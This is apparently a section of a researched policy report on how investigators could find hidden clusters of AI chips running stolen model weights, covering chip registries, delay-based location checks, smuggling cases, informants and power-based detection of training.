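Some of the methods for detecting cryptocurrency mines would also work for AI servers. The servers are loud and hot, neighbors can complain about them, and a rack in an abandoned house would look as strange to a utility as a bitcoin mine. Careless operators could well get caught this way. A careful one would rent a commercial building with enough power and pay the bill on time, so the authorities would see only a customer whose electricity use is high but plausible. To learn more from the outside, they would need other records, such as records of the equipment. Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues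 (2026), economists at the International Monetary Fund, use import records of mining machines to study cryptocurrency mining in *What Drives Crypto Mining?*

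## Can AI chips be followed from the factory to the rack?

AI chips leave records when a factory makes them, another company builds them into servers, and a customer pays for them and takes delivery, all before anyone switches them on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers, partly because many small sites can work together as one. If investigators knew where every chip was, they wouldn't have to recognize a cluster from its cooling equipment or electricity bill.

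### Why new chips are easier to count than old ones

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Nvidia designs most of them, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all the processors. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns using light. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines for the finest patterns. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's weights. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package. Koopmanschap and Barten know of no other supplier that can do this at a similar scale and quality.

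Production is even more concentrated at the level of factories. According to a post by an author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Inspectors could install cameras in those plants, count parts at several stages of production and check that defective ones are destroyed. Every finished chip needs both a processor and memory, so the memory makers' deliveries would provide a second count.

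Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chips from the factory would be enough to keep new chips under control. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center, and governments could halt production if the tracking failed. The method applies to clusters of any size, although stealing chips in transit is easier when the thief needs only a few. Secret factories are not yet a serious worry because plants that can make frontier chips are too large and complex to build covertly.

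Old chips are much harder to count than new ones. Inspectors start with a known number of new chips in a known place, but for old chips they have to reconstruct years of sales, resales and repairs from records kept for other purposes. Even perfect control of the factories would not help them find a server that has already been stolen. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records with mandatory reporting, intelligence work and inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most owners to declare their chips when an agreement begins, leaving investigators to look for the rest.

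### How a registry would work

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. The maker would enter each chip when it leaves the factory. The seller and buyer would both report every sale, so a false report by one would conflict with the other's. The final buyer would give the address where the chip is installed.

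Inspectors could then draw up a balance for each owner:

missing chips = chips received − chips passed on − chips scrapped − chips found on site

Checking a register of chips against what is in a data center requires someone to look at the chips, but inspectors can check a random sample instead of all of them. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips on the register and 100 are missing. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only eight are missing, enough for one server, the chance falls to about 22%. To have a 95% chance of detecting one missing server, inspectors would need to check more than 3,000 chips.

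Spot checks therefore work well against a company that diverts much of its stock, but poorly against an employee who removes one server. Even a complete count would miss some chips a thief could use, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without registering them.

No registry covers the world's AI chips today. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who said that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. American officials have hidden location trackers in some shipments that they thought likely to be diverted to China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites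 Reuters. Such a tracker shows where the chips are only until someone finds it or takes the chips out of the box.

### What the ownership figures cover

The best public substitute for a registry is Epoch AI's estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to a particular company. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and grouped 3.36 million under smaller companies and unknown owners.

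These are probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents in the "Other" category and described it as around 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say whether their figures date from before or after the correction. The unit matters when counting hardware, because one of Google's recent chips counts as 2.3 H100s.

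Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the chips rather than following individual ones. Its analysts start from chipmakers' reported revenue and divide the chips among buyers using company statements, outside analysts' estimates and news reports. They run many simulations with different assumptions and publish the middle result. Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together control about two thirds of the total. The method works well for measuring owners of that size, but it can't detect whether one of them has lost a server, or even a thousand servers.

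A chip without a known owner may belong to a university, hospital or small cloud company that no analyst has studied, rather than to someone hiding it. Some chips counted as sold are also still on their way to a data center, because chipmakers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Installation can take weeks or months more. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

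The limit could be too low, because even chips with a known owner can be hidden. It is also of little use against small clusters. A million H100s would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, and a thief may need only one or two of them.

### Owners, addresses and users

Epoch AI's ownership figures don't include locations. An American company may build data centers on several continents, and a Chinese one can rent chips abroad. Customs records can help identify the country where chips are located. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a tool that uses these records to estimate each country's share of AI computing power, but national totals don't show where the chips are within a country.

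The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows that AI chips can end up far from their buyer. Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Earlier in 2026, Indonesian police searched its local subsidiary because the FBI wanted to trace some of the chips. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no AI chips, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). An unnamed Indonesian official said investigators believed much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet.

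Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). This census is the balance described above, but it comes years late, and the company under suspicion is paying for it. Its value will depend on whether outsiders can check the serial numbers.

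The name on an invoice can also mislead. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that the two companies have Chinese owners. Even when a chip is at the right address and its true owner is on record, someone else may be using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

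In November 2026 the US government moved, with a separate rule, to stop foreign adversaries from using advanced chips remotely through overseas data centers, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Chip tracking could also miss a thief who rents a server to run stolen weights, because every entry in the chip registry could be correct.

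### Chips that have already gone missing

Smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips can escape export controls that a major government is trying to enforce. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is not publicly documented.

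For an earlier estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several can advertise the same chips.

Trade statistics provide a way to check where chips go without relying on sellers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap suggests that exporters hid shipments from Malaysian customs that importers then declared in China. A sixfold difference in one product is hard to explain by the innocent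 discrepancies that are common in trade data. The figures suggest a route and a rough value for the shipments, but they don't identify the buyers or the buildings where the servers ended up.

A serial number can be used to trace a single machine. In November 2026, Bloomberg found serial numbers in Chinese documents that identified a system at a Shanghai data center with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, used its records to match the system to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte said it didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

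The system has as many chips as the GB300 rack that can run about 2,000 conversations with K2.6, so a paper trail can expose a cluster far too small for satellites to recognize. The manufacturer knew the first buyer and the documents gave the final location, but nobody had recorded the transfer between them. The discovery also depended on someone in China writing down the serial numbers and a journalist obtaining the documents. Without those documents, Gigabyte's records would have shown a routine sale to Malaysia.

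Prosecutors have brought cases involving much larger quantities. In March 2026 they indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that they charged three people, apparently in the same case, in connection with $2.5 billion of chips. That would buy about 80,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

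Deals worth billions involve many employees, banks and carriers, any of whom may leave evidence, so the known cases are probably larger than the typical one. A person who wanted to run a stolen model could buy one eight-chip server, and the known cases are little help in estimating the chance of catching someone who makes a single purchase of that size.

### Measuring distance by delay

A chip could also help to prove where it is. In the most promising method, a computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

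maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds. In practice it would need longer, since signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely follow a straight line.

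A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. Cheating is difficult because an operator can easily add delay but can't remove it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers the method much harder to fool than GPS. It is also much less precise, though precise enough for export control. It can distinguish Malaysia from China, but it can't identify a specific building and would have difficulty with a site close to a border. IAPS expects a software-only version to be feasible and fairly cheap, and to work best alongside a central registry.

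The secret key is the main technical weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. A different device near the landmark server could then answer in the chip's place. According to the paper, location checks will therefore probably need better protection against tampering.

A more basic problem is that a covert cluster can stay offline. Its chips don't need an internet connection to run a stolen model, and without one they can't receive requests or answer them. Investigators would see only that the chips had stopped responding, which also happens when chips are broken, in storage or switched off. If 1% of a million chips were unresponsive for innocent reasons, investigators would have 10,000 to explain, and a hidden server with eight chips would raise the total to 10,008.

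*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that checking a chip's location by signal delay is more robust than video inspections or inventory software, and cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. It recommends using both signal checks and physical inspections, with inspectors following up leads from the signals. It also says one body should know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several sales, so that responsibility doesn't get lost between owners. CSET expects such a system to make smuggling more expensive and to produce useful leads, but argues that the system's shortcomings have had too little attention.

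### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of these checks. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 but has not become law. Congress is negotiating it as part of the annual defense bill, whose final text is due in December 2026, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Commerce could choose location checks by signal delay or something weaker. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists options including periodic audits at the buyer's site and regular certification by an American company that it still has all its chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic"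 inspections need not be random, and that an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors come. This seems right, since the 95% in the example above holds only if the owner can't predict which chips inspectors will ask to see, or when.

Nvidia's position on the technology is unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

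Even in its strictest form, the act would leave large gaps in a search for stolen models. It covers chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries, so a thief could buy a server in the United States without any location check. The act is also meant to detect chips that have gone to the wrong country, and moving a server from a declared data center in Kuala Lumpur to a rented shop across town would barely change the delay.

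### How many chips a treaty would miss

A treaty with worldwide inspections would go much further than the act. The MIRI author is optimistic that it could locate the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. The author guesses that inspectors would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but stresses that nobody knows. This range includes both chips that owners hide before the treaty begins and ordinary chips that someone pools for AI.

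That would be a very successful count, since the low figure is 0.05% of the 20 million total and the high one is 2.5%. For a treaty that aims to stop giant training runs, the author thinks the remainder would probably be too small to be a major concern. The remainder could matter more if the worry is a stolen model. The table converts each quantity into eight-chip servers, assuming they all use H200s. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and each server can run 16 conversations with K2.6.

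| Chips | H100-equivalents | Eight-chip servers | Simultaneous conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI author's guess, low end | 10,000 | 1,250 | 20,000 |
| MIRI author's guess, high end | 500,000 | 62,500 | 1 million |
| Smuggled to China through 2025, Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 82,500 | 1.3 million |
| Unaccounted for, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million | 125,000 | 2 million |

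At the low end, 1,250 groups could each have a server large enough for a model like K2.6. Larger models would each need two or more servers. If the missing chips were newer, there would be fewer servers, but each would hold a larger model and serve more conversations.

More chips have probably entered China illegally than the MIRI author expects to escape monitoring worldwide. That estimate could still be right, because the Chinese government may know where many of the smuggled chips are, even though they are hidden from the United States. The draft treaty depends on China joining and declaring its chips. If it did so honestly, most of the smuggled chips would come under monitoring; otherwise, the number escaping could be well above 500,000.

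The total is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. If 2.5% of that quarter's shipments went unaccounted for, that would be 50,000 H100-equivalents, five times the author's low figure for the whole world.

### Broken chips, gaming cards and Chinese production

Hidden chips fail with use, so the hidden stock shrinks each year if its owners can't get new ones. The MIRI author knows of no good estimate of how fast this happens. If 5% failed every year, 500,000 chips would fall to about 300,000 in ten years, and at 10% they would fall to about 175,000. These losses would help a treaty meant to last for decades, but a thief with one server and a few spare chips could fine-tune a model and run it for years before failures became a serious obstacle.

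An owner can also report a working chip as broken and keep it, so inspectors would need to see any chip reported broken, or its remains, before removing it from the registry.

Consumer graphics cards are a larger gap. Gamers buy them in great numbers, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them would have just enough memory to hold the 4-bit version of K2.6, although slower links between the cards would reduce its speed. The MIRI author thinks a scheme to buy and modify many gaming cards would be very easy to detect. That is plausible for a large project, which would need thousands of cards, but an order for 18 would look like a purchase by a small animation studio.

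China has its own emerging supply chain for AI chips, led by Huawei, and American export rules give nobody the right to count what Chinese factories make. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have to monitor those factories as they would TSMC's, and production would stop at any factory they couldn't track. Without a treaty, foreign analysts can only estimate China's output, and a registry based on Nvidia's serial numbers would miss every chip Huawei sells.

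## What can informants, intercepts and documents find?

A single server in a rented room can be hard to notice if it has an ordinary air conditioner, a paid electricity bill and chips that no registry lists. But some people know what it is for, and others may still have records of messages and payments by whoever bought it or installed the model. Intelligence services and police can search for this evidence, which may reveal the server's purpose as well as its location.

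### Where an investigation can start

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned AI research. It treats watching known suspects and finding unknown ones as separate tasks. The same division applies to stolen models, because most intelligence methods are useful only once investigators have a lead.

To intercept communications, an agency needs a phone number, an account or a network address to watch. It is most likely to get one from the theft itself. If a developer notices that someone has copied its weights, its logs may show which account did it and where the data went. The destination may be a hacked computer that only passed the data on, but investigators can try to trace the data from there. Even when traffic is encrypted, they can often see who is exchanging data and how much, which might expose a training run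 spread over several sites. If the developer never notices the theft, investigators may have no reason to look until a cyberattack or a model's answers suggest that a copy is running somewhere.

Bank records are easy to search for a name or a known seller. Scher suggests using them to detect chip rentals and hiring. Renting an eight-chip B300 server at $17,500 a month costs about $210,000 a year, which is strange for a private person but normal for a software company. Investigators may therefore do better to start from the seller than to look for unusual payments. If they get the customer list of a server dealer or cloud company, they can check which customers have no visible business that needs AI chips.

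Purchase orders, customs forms and delivery notes can connect a machine to an address, as serial numbers did for the smuggled rack in Shanghai. This works only if investigators have a product, a seller or a serial number to search for, and if someone kept the papers.

Tracking where skilled staff go is useful only if their skills are rare. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could plausibly help to advance frontier AI, few enough for an agency to notice when several of them join a company with no product. Running a stolen model on free software takes much more common skills. There are tens of millions of software engineers and AI chip company employees, far too many to follow. Staff movements are better evidence of a project to improve a stolen model than of one that only runs it. AI agents may soon do much of the work in both kinds of project.

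Agencies can also recruit an informant, or send an officer who poses as a chip dealer or as a recruiter for a secret project. These operations need a suspect, or at least a market to enter, but a whistleblower can report a cluster that nobody suspected. Scher informally ranks eight ways to deal with covert projects by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, and puts whistleblowers first.

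### Sixteen chips and a published paper

*Seize puces NVIDIA ont entraîné l'IA d'un satellite acheté par l'Iran* (Loupia, 2026) cites a December 2026 CNBC report that Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, had used 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train a model to recognize objects in satellite images. A cluster of that size is far too small to pick out from satellites or electricity records. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had bought one of the company's satellites and reportedly used it to watch American bases before and after attacking them.

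Chang Guang's use of the chips was public. CNBC cited research from July 2025, and the company, date and number of chips match *CGEarthEye* (2025), in which Chang Guang's researchers describe 150 days of training on 16 A800s. They produced five models with a combined 2.1 billion parameters and tested them on tasks such as finding buildings and construction cranes in Shenzhen. Their largest model beat SkySense, an earlier model trained on at least 640 A100s, on four of seven tests.

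An A800 is an A100 with slower links, made for the Chinese market, and is about a third as fast as an H100. The whole cluster was therefore equal to about five H100s, too few to require registration under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, 150 days of training comes to about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which the treaty would allow only with approval and monitoring. The cluster became known because its owners wrote about it. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of fewer than eight H100s, and considers them effectively undetectable.

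Even so, connecting the chips to Iran took a long time. The training must have started by early March 2025, at least 21 months before CNBC's report on December 3, 2026. By the time of that report, the paper had been public for about 17 months. According to Stephen N R, in *American chips, Iranian strikes*, the Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of the satellite, and the Financial Times revealed the deal about 19 months later, in April 2026, from Iranian military documents. China's foreign ministry denied the story. The United States imposed sanctions on Chang Guang in May, so the company was already an obvious subject for investigation when reporters made the link to Nvidia. The Yeshiva World's *NVIDIA EXPOSED* credits a private intelligence firm, Tesari, with the findings behind CNBC's report.

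The case is not an example of evasion. Nvidia told CNBC that it had supplied its Chinese customers within American export rules. The United States tightened those rules in October 2023, and nobody has established when Chang Guang's researchers got their chips. Stephen N R notes that CNBC could not tell whether Iran had used the model on the images linked to its attacks. Still, the case shows that documents can reveal a cluster's size, owner and purpose when no outside sensor would have noticed it. Researchers publish to get credit for their work, a motive that people running stolen weights don't share. A few of them might publish for ideological reasons, and Scher recommends monitoring public AI research to find them.

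### A reactor that looked like a box

Syria tried to hide the nuclear reactor it built at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert. The first clues were visits by North Koreans and purchases of equipment. SpaceWar's *Syrian reactor was almost operational* summarizes a briefing by American intelligence officials, who said that senior staff from Yongbyon, North Korea's nuclear complex, visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001. In 2002, North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria.

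These clues did not show what the building was, and from outside it looked like a plain box. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that the officials had been collecting information since 2001 but received nothing that identified the site as a reactor until spring 2007. The decisive evidence was photographs from inside the building, which showed a reactor core like the one at Yongbyon. Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) described them as the first real evidence. "BoE" stands for "Box on the Euphrates", the building's nickname.

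Israel destroyed the reactor on September 6, 2007, before it had any nuclear fuel. The White House publicly identified it on April 24, 2008, in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008). Intelligence services had needed about six years from the start of construction to identify the reactor, and the public had to wait another year. Officials told The Washington Times (2008) that they had kept quiet for the seven months after the strike to avoid provoking a wider conflict. President Assad denied everything in an interview carried by the same newspaper. He asked why a nuclear site would have no anti-aircraft guns, though guns would have drawn attention to the building.

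Staff movements were useful in this case because few people had the relevant skills. North Korea was the only country to have built this type of reactor in 35 years. According to Michigan Public (2008), another photograph showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, and American diplomats recognized the North Korean because they had met him in negotiations. An engineer who installs a stolen model is unlikely to be so well known.

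The six-year delay would matter more for an AI cluster than for a reactor. A reactor is harmless until it is finished, so Israel could still act in time. A stolen model can be used as soon as its server is running, and a small fine-tuning job takes about an hour.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency also depends on voluntary tips from governments with spies and satellites to help it find secret nuclear sites. The agency's older inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons program involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Iraq came close, which led governments to strengthen the system. The stronger system has had no known major failures, but that record cannot include undiscovered sites.

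### How many people can keep a secret?

Every person who knows about a cluster might expose it. Suppose that each of N people has the same small chance p of talking in any year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one has talked after t years is

chance of a leak = 1 − exp(−N × p × t)

Here N × p × t is the expected number of leaks, and exp(−N × p × t) is the chance that there are none.

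*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a slightly more complicated version of the formula to judge whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. Grimes estimated leak rates from three real secrets that insiders exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the withholding of treatment from men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of leaking by the time it came out. Setting the chance of a leak to one half gives p = 0.69 / (N × t). For the NSA, with 30,000 people and six years, that is about 4 in a million per person per year.

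Grimes's own formula gives a rate of 4.09 in a million for the NSA, almost the same for Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI. The table applies the lowest and highest rates to a small and a large group.

| Yearly chance that one person talks | 20 people, 1 year | 20 people, 5 years | 2,000 people, 1 year | 2,000 people, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million | 0.008% | 0.04% | 0.8% | 4% |
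| 245 in a million | 0.5% | 2.4% | 39% | 91% |

The percentages are very uncertain. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) began a discussion on the journal's website, where one commenter objected that three cases could not give a general rate when one result was more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. The mathematical flaw affects only groups whose size changes over time. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equations for those groups, and the results for groups of constant size did not change.

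Grimes deliberately used high headcounts, which lowers the rate. For example, every NSA employee was counted as if all of them had known about the surveillance. If only 300 knew, the rate would be 100 times higher. The Correspondent's *how long does it take for a conspiracy to come out* points out that we know only about the secrets that came out. Including those that never did would lower the rate by an amount nobody can measure. Grimes also left out discovery by outsiders, so the model doesn't estimate the chance that an intercept or a bank record exposes the group.

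The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than any single percentage. If the risk is small and members of both groups are equally likely to talk, 2,000 people are about 100 times as likely to leak as 20, whatever the rate. Members of a small, handpicked group are probably more loyal, which would widen the gap. A national program with its own data centers and research staff might well involve 2,000 people. A criminal group running one server could need fewer than 20, and the landlord and the server dealer would not have to know what the server was for.

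### Rewards, protection and false tips

Governments can try to make each person more likely to talk. A group of 20 would have an even chance of leaking within a year if each member had a 3.5% chance of talking that year, about 140 times Grimes's highest rate. Such an increase would be hard to achieve with any reward program, but it may be possible for some groups, since the three cases behind Grimes's rates all involved people who exposed their own employers without being promised a reward.

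Scher models such a program on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and protects them from retaliation. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Linking rewards to penalties discourages false tips, because they earn nothing. But a hidden state program or a criminal gang may never pay a fine, so a treaty organization would need its own fund for rewards.

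Money is a weak incentive where the courts and police answer to the people running the cluster. An insider there may risk prison or worse, and relatives may suffer too. Scher therefore proposes anonymous channels, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a group of 20, where any leaked detail may point to one of a few people. Asylum helps only those who can leave the country. These protections are likely to work best for employees of companies in countries with reliable courts, and worst for staff of a secret state program. Such a program is also the kind of operator best able to block other searches.

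Large rewards and offers of asylum can also attract liars. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and American officials cited his account in making the case for war. Honest informants can be wrong too, since a neighbor who hears loud fans can't tell whether the computers inside are running a stolen model or mining bitcoin.

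A hotline can be useful even if most of its tips are false. Suppose it receives 1,000 tips a year and five are true. If checks of company, bank and import records keep four of the true tips and reject 95% of the false ones, investigators will have about 54 sites to visit, four of them real. That is manageable, whereas a satellite search could wrongly flag tens of thousands of buildings. If there were only one real cluster, and one true tip among the 1,000, investigators would visit about 50 innocent sites and there would still be a one-in-five chance that the checks had rejected the true tip.

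Someone must also be able to visit the site. Police can get a warrant in their own country, but a foreign government needs an agreement that lets inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this power.

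## Can an inspector tell training from inference?

Inspectors who get inside a data center can't tell what the servers are computing by looking at them. If an operator says they are all running inference, inspectors would need workload classification to check. This means using power, telemetry or network traffic to infer whether chips are training a model, running inference or doing something else. The distinction matters under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which restricts training, including fine-tuning, but not inference.

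### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. Each cycle runs a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), traces the error back to individual weights (the backward pass), and updates those weights. When many chips share a job, none can start the next cycle until all have finished and combined their corrections.

This waiting makes the chips' power use rise and fall together. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes power swinging between near-peak and near-idle within seconds across thousands of chips at once, so the swings don't average out. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster may shed 80% to 95% of its load in a fraction of a second, and may do this every few seconds.

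Inference needs only the forward pass, and requests start and finish at different times. The server adds requests to its batch and removes them at every step, so its power use fluctuates irregularly. It also switches between reading prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and writing answers, which depends mostly on how fast the chips can read their memory.

An inspector can't tell training from inference from a single snapshot of the chips' activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried 286 ways of running models on an H100 without training them. In 101 of these, the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic was within the range they had measured for training. An inspector therefore has to watch how the activity changes over time.

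### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari read nine such counters once a second on nine types of chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. They collected 1,404 runs, including 421 in which they disguised training as something else. They built a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred simple decision trees on each case.

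The program correctly labeled 98.2% of 30-second stretches as training or not training. Its false-alarm rate was 3.06%, so in a data center where 10,000 chips are running lawful inference, it would flag about 306 of them at any moment. A thief fine-tuning a model on eight more chips would raise the total only to about 314. An inspector could set a stricter threshold or wait for repeated alarms, but if certain lawful jobs resemble training, the program would keep flagging the chips that run them. The experiment also left out servers that answer many users at once. That is much of the work in a commercial AI data center, so the false-alarm rate there could be quite different.

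The inspector also has to be able to trust the counters' readings. A cloud provider checking a customer can trust them, because the customer controls only the software on the rented machine. An owner who controls the whole machine could report false readings. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari assume tamper-resistant hardware, which engineers still have to develop.

### A probe on the power cable

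Inspectors can avoid relying on the operator's readings by bringing their own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and recorded changes in the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models (4 to 21 billion parameters) and 25 tasks unrelated to AI.

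The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not used to develop it. The most useful clue was the weight update, when the chip briefly draws less current, probably because memory speed limits this step. Accuracy was still about 95% with a slower probe that took 38,000 readings a second.

However, the inference recordings covered only models reading prompts, not writing answers. The results also came from a single chip, and a later test suggests that they may not carry over to other workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to new recordings from an H200. The version trained only on ordinary work wrongly flagged 2.4% of prompt reading as training and missed one hidden training run. The version that had also learned from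 disguised training caught that run but flagged all of the prompt reading. Kimpson's equipment sampled more slowly, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

Putting a probe on every chip would also be a major undertaking. A site with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the authority would have to monitor continuously on site.

### One meter for the whole building

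A single meter on the building's power supply would be much cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on simulated data, because companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. The simulated training load is based on a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), in which high-power computing fills 55% to 80% of each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference load themselves and have not checked it against real measurements.

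In the simulation, a large training run goes through roughly one cycle a second. The pace drifts when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

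score = average of (strength of the chosen frequency − penalty for changing frequency)

The method measures the strength of each frequency relative to the others in the same frame. A training run scores well because its rhythm is strong and changes slowly. Inference fluctuates randomly. Its fluctuations may be strong in one frame, but the method has to keep jumping between frequencies to follow them, and each jump incurs a penalty that lowers the score.

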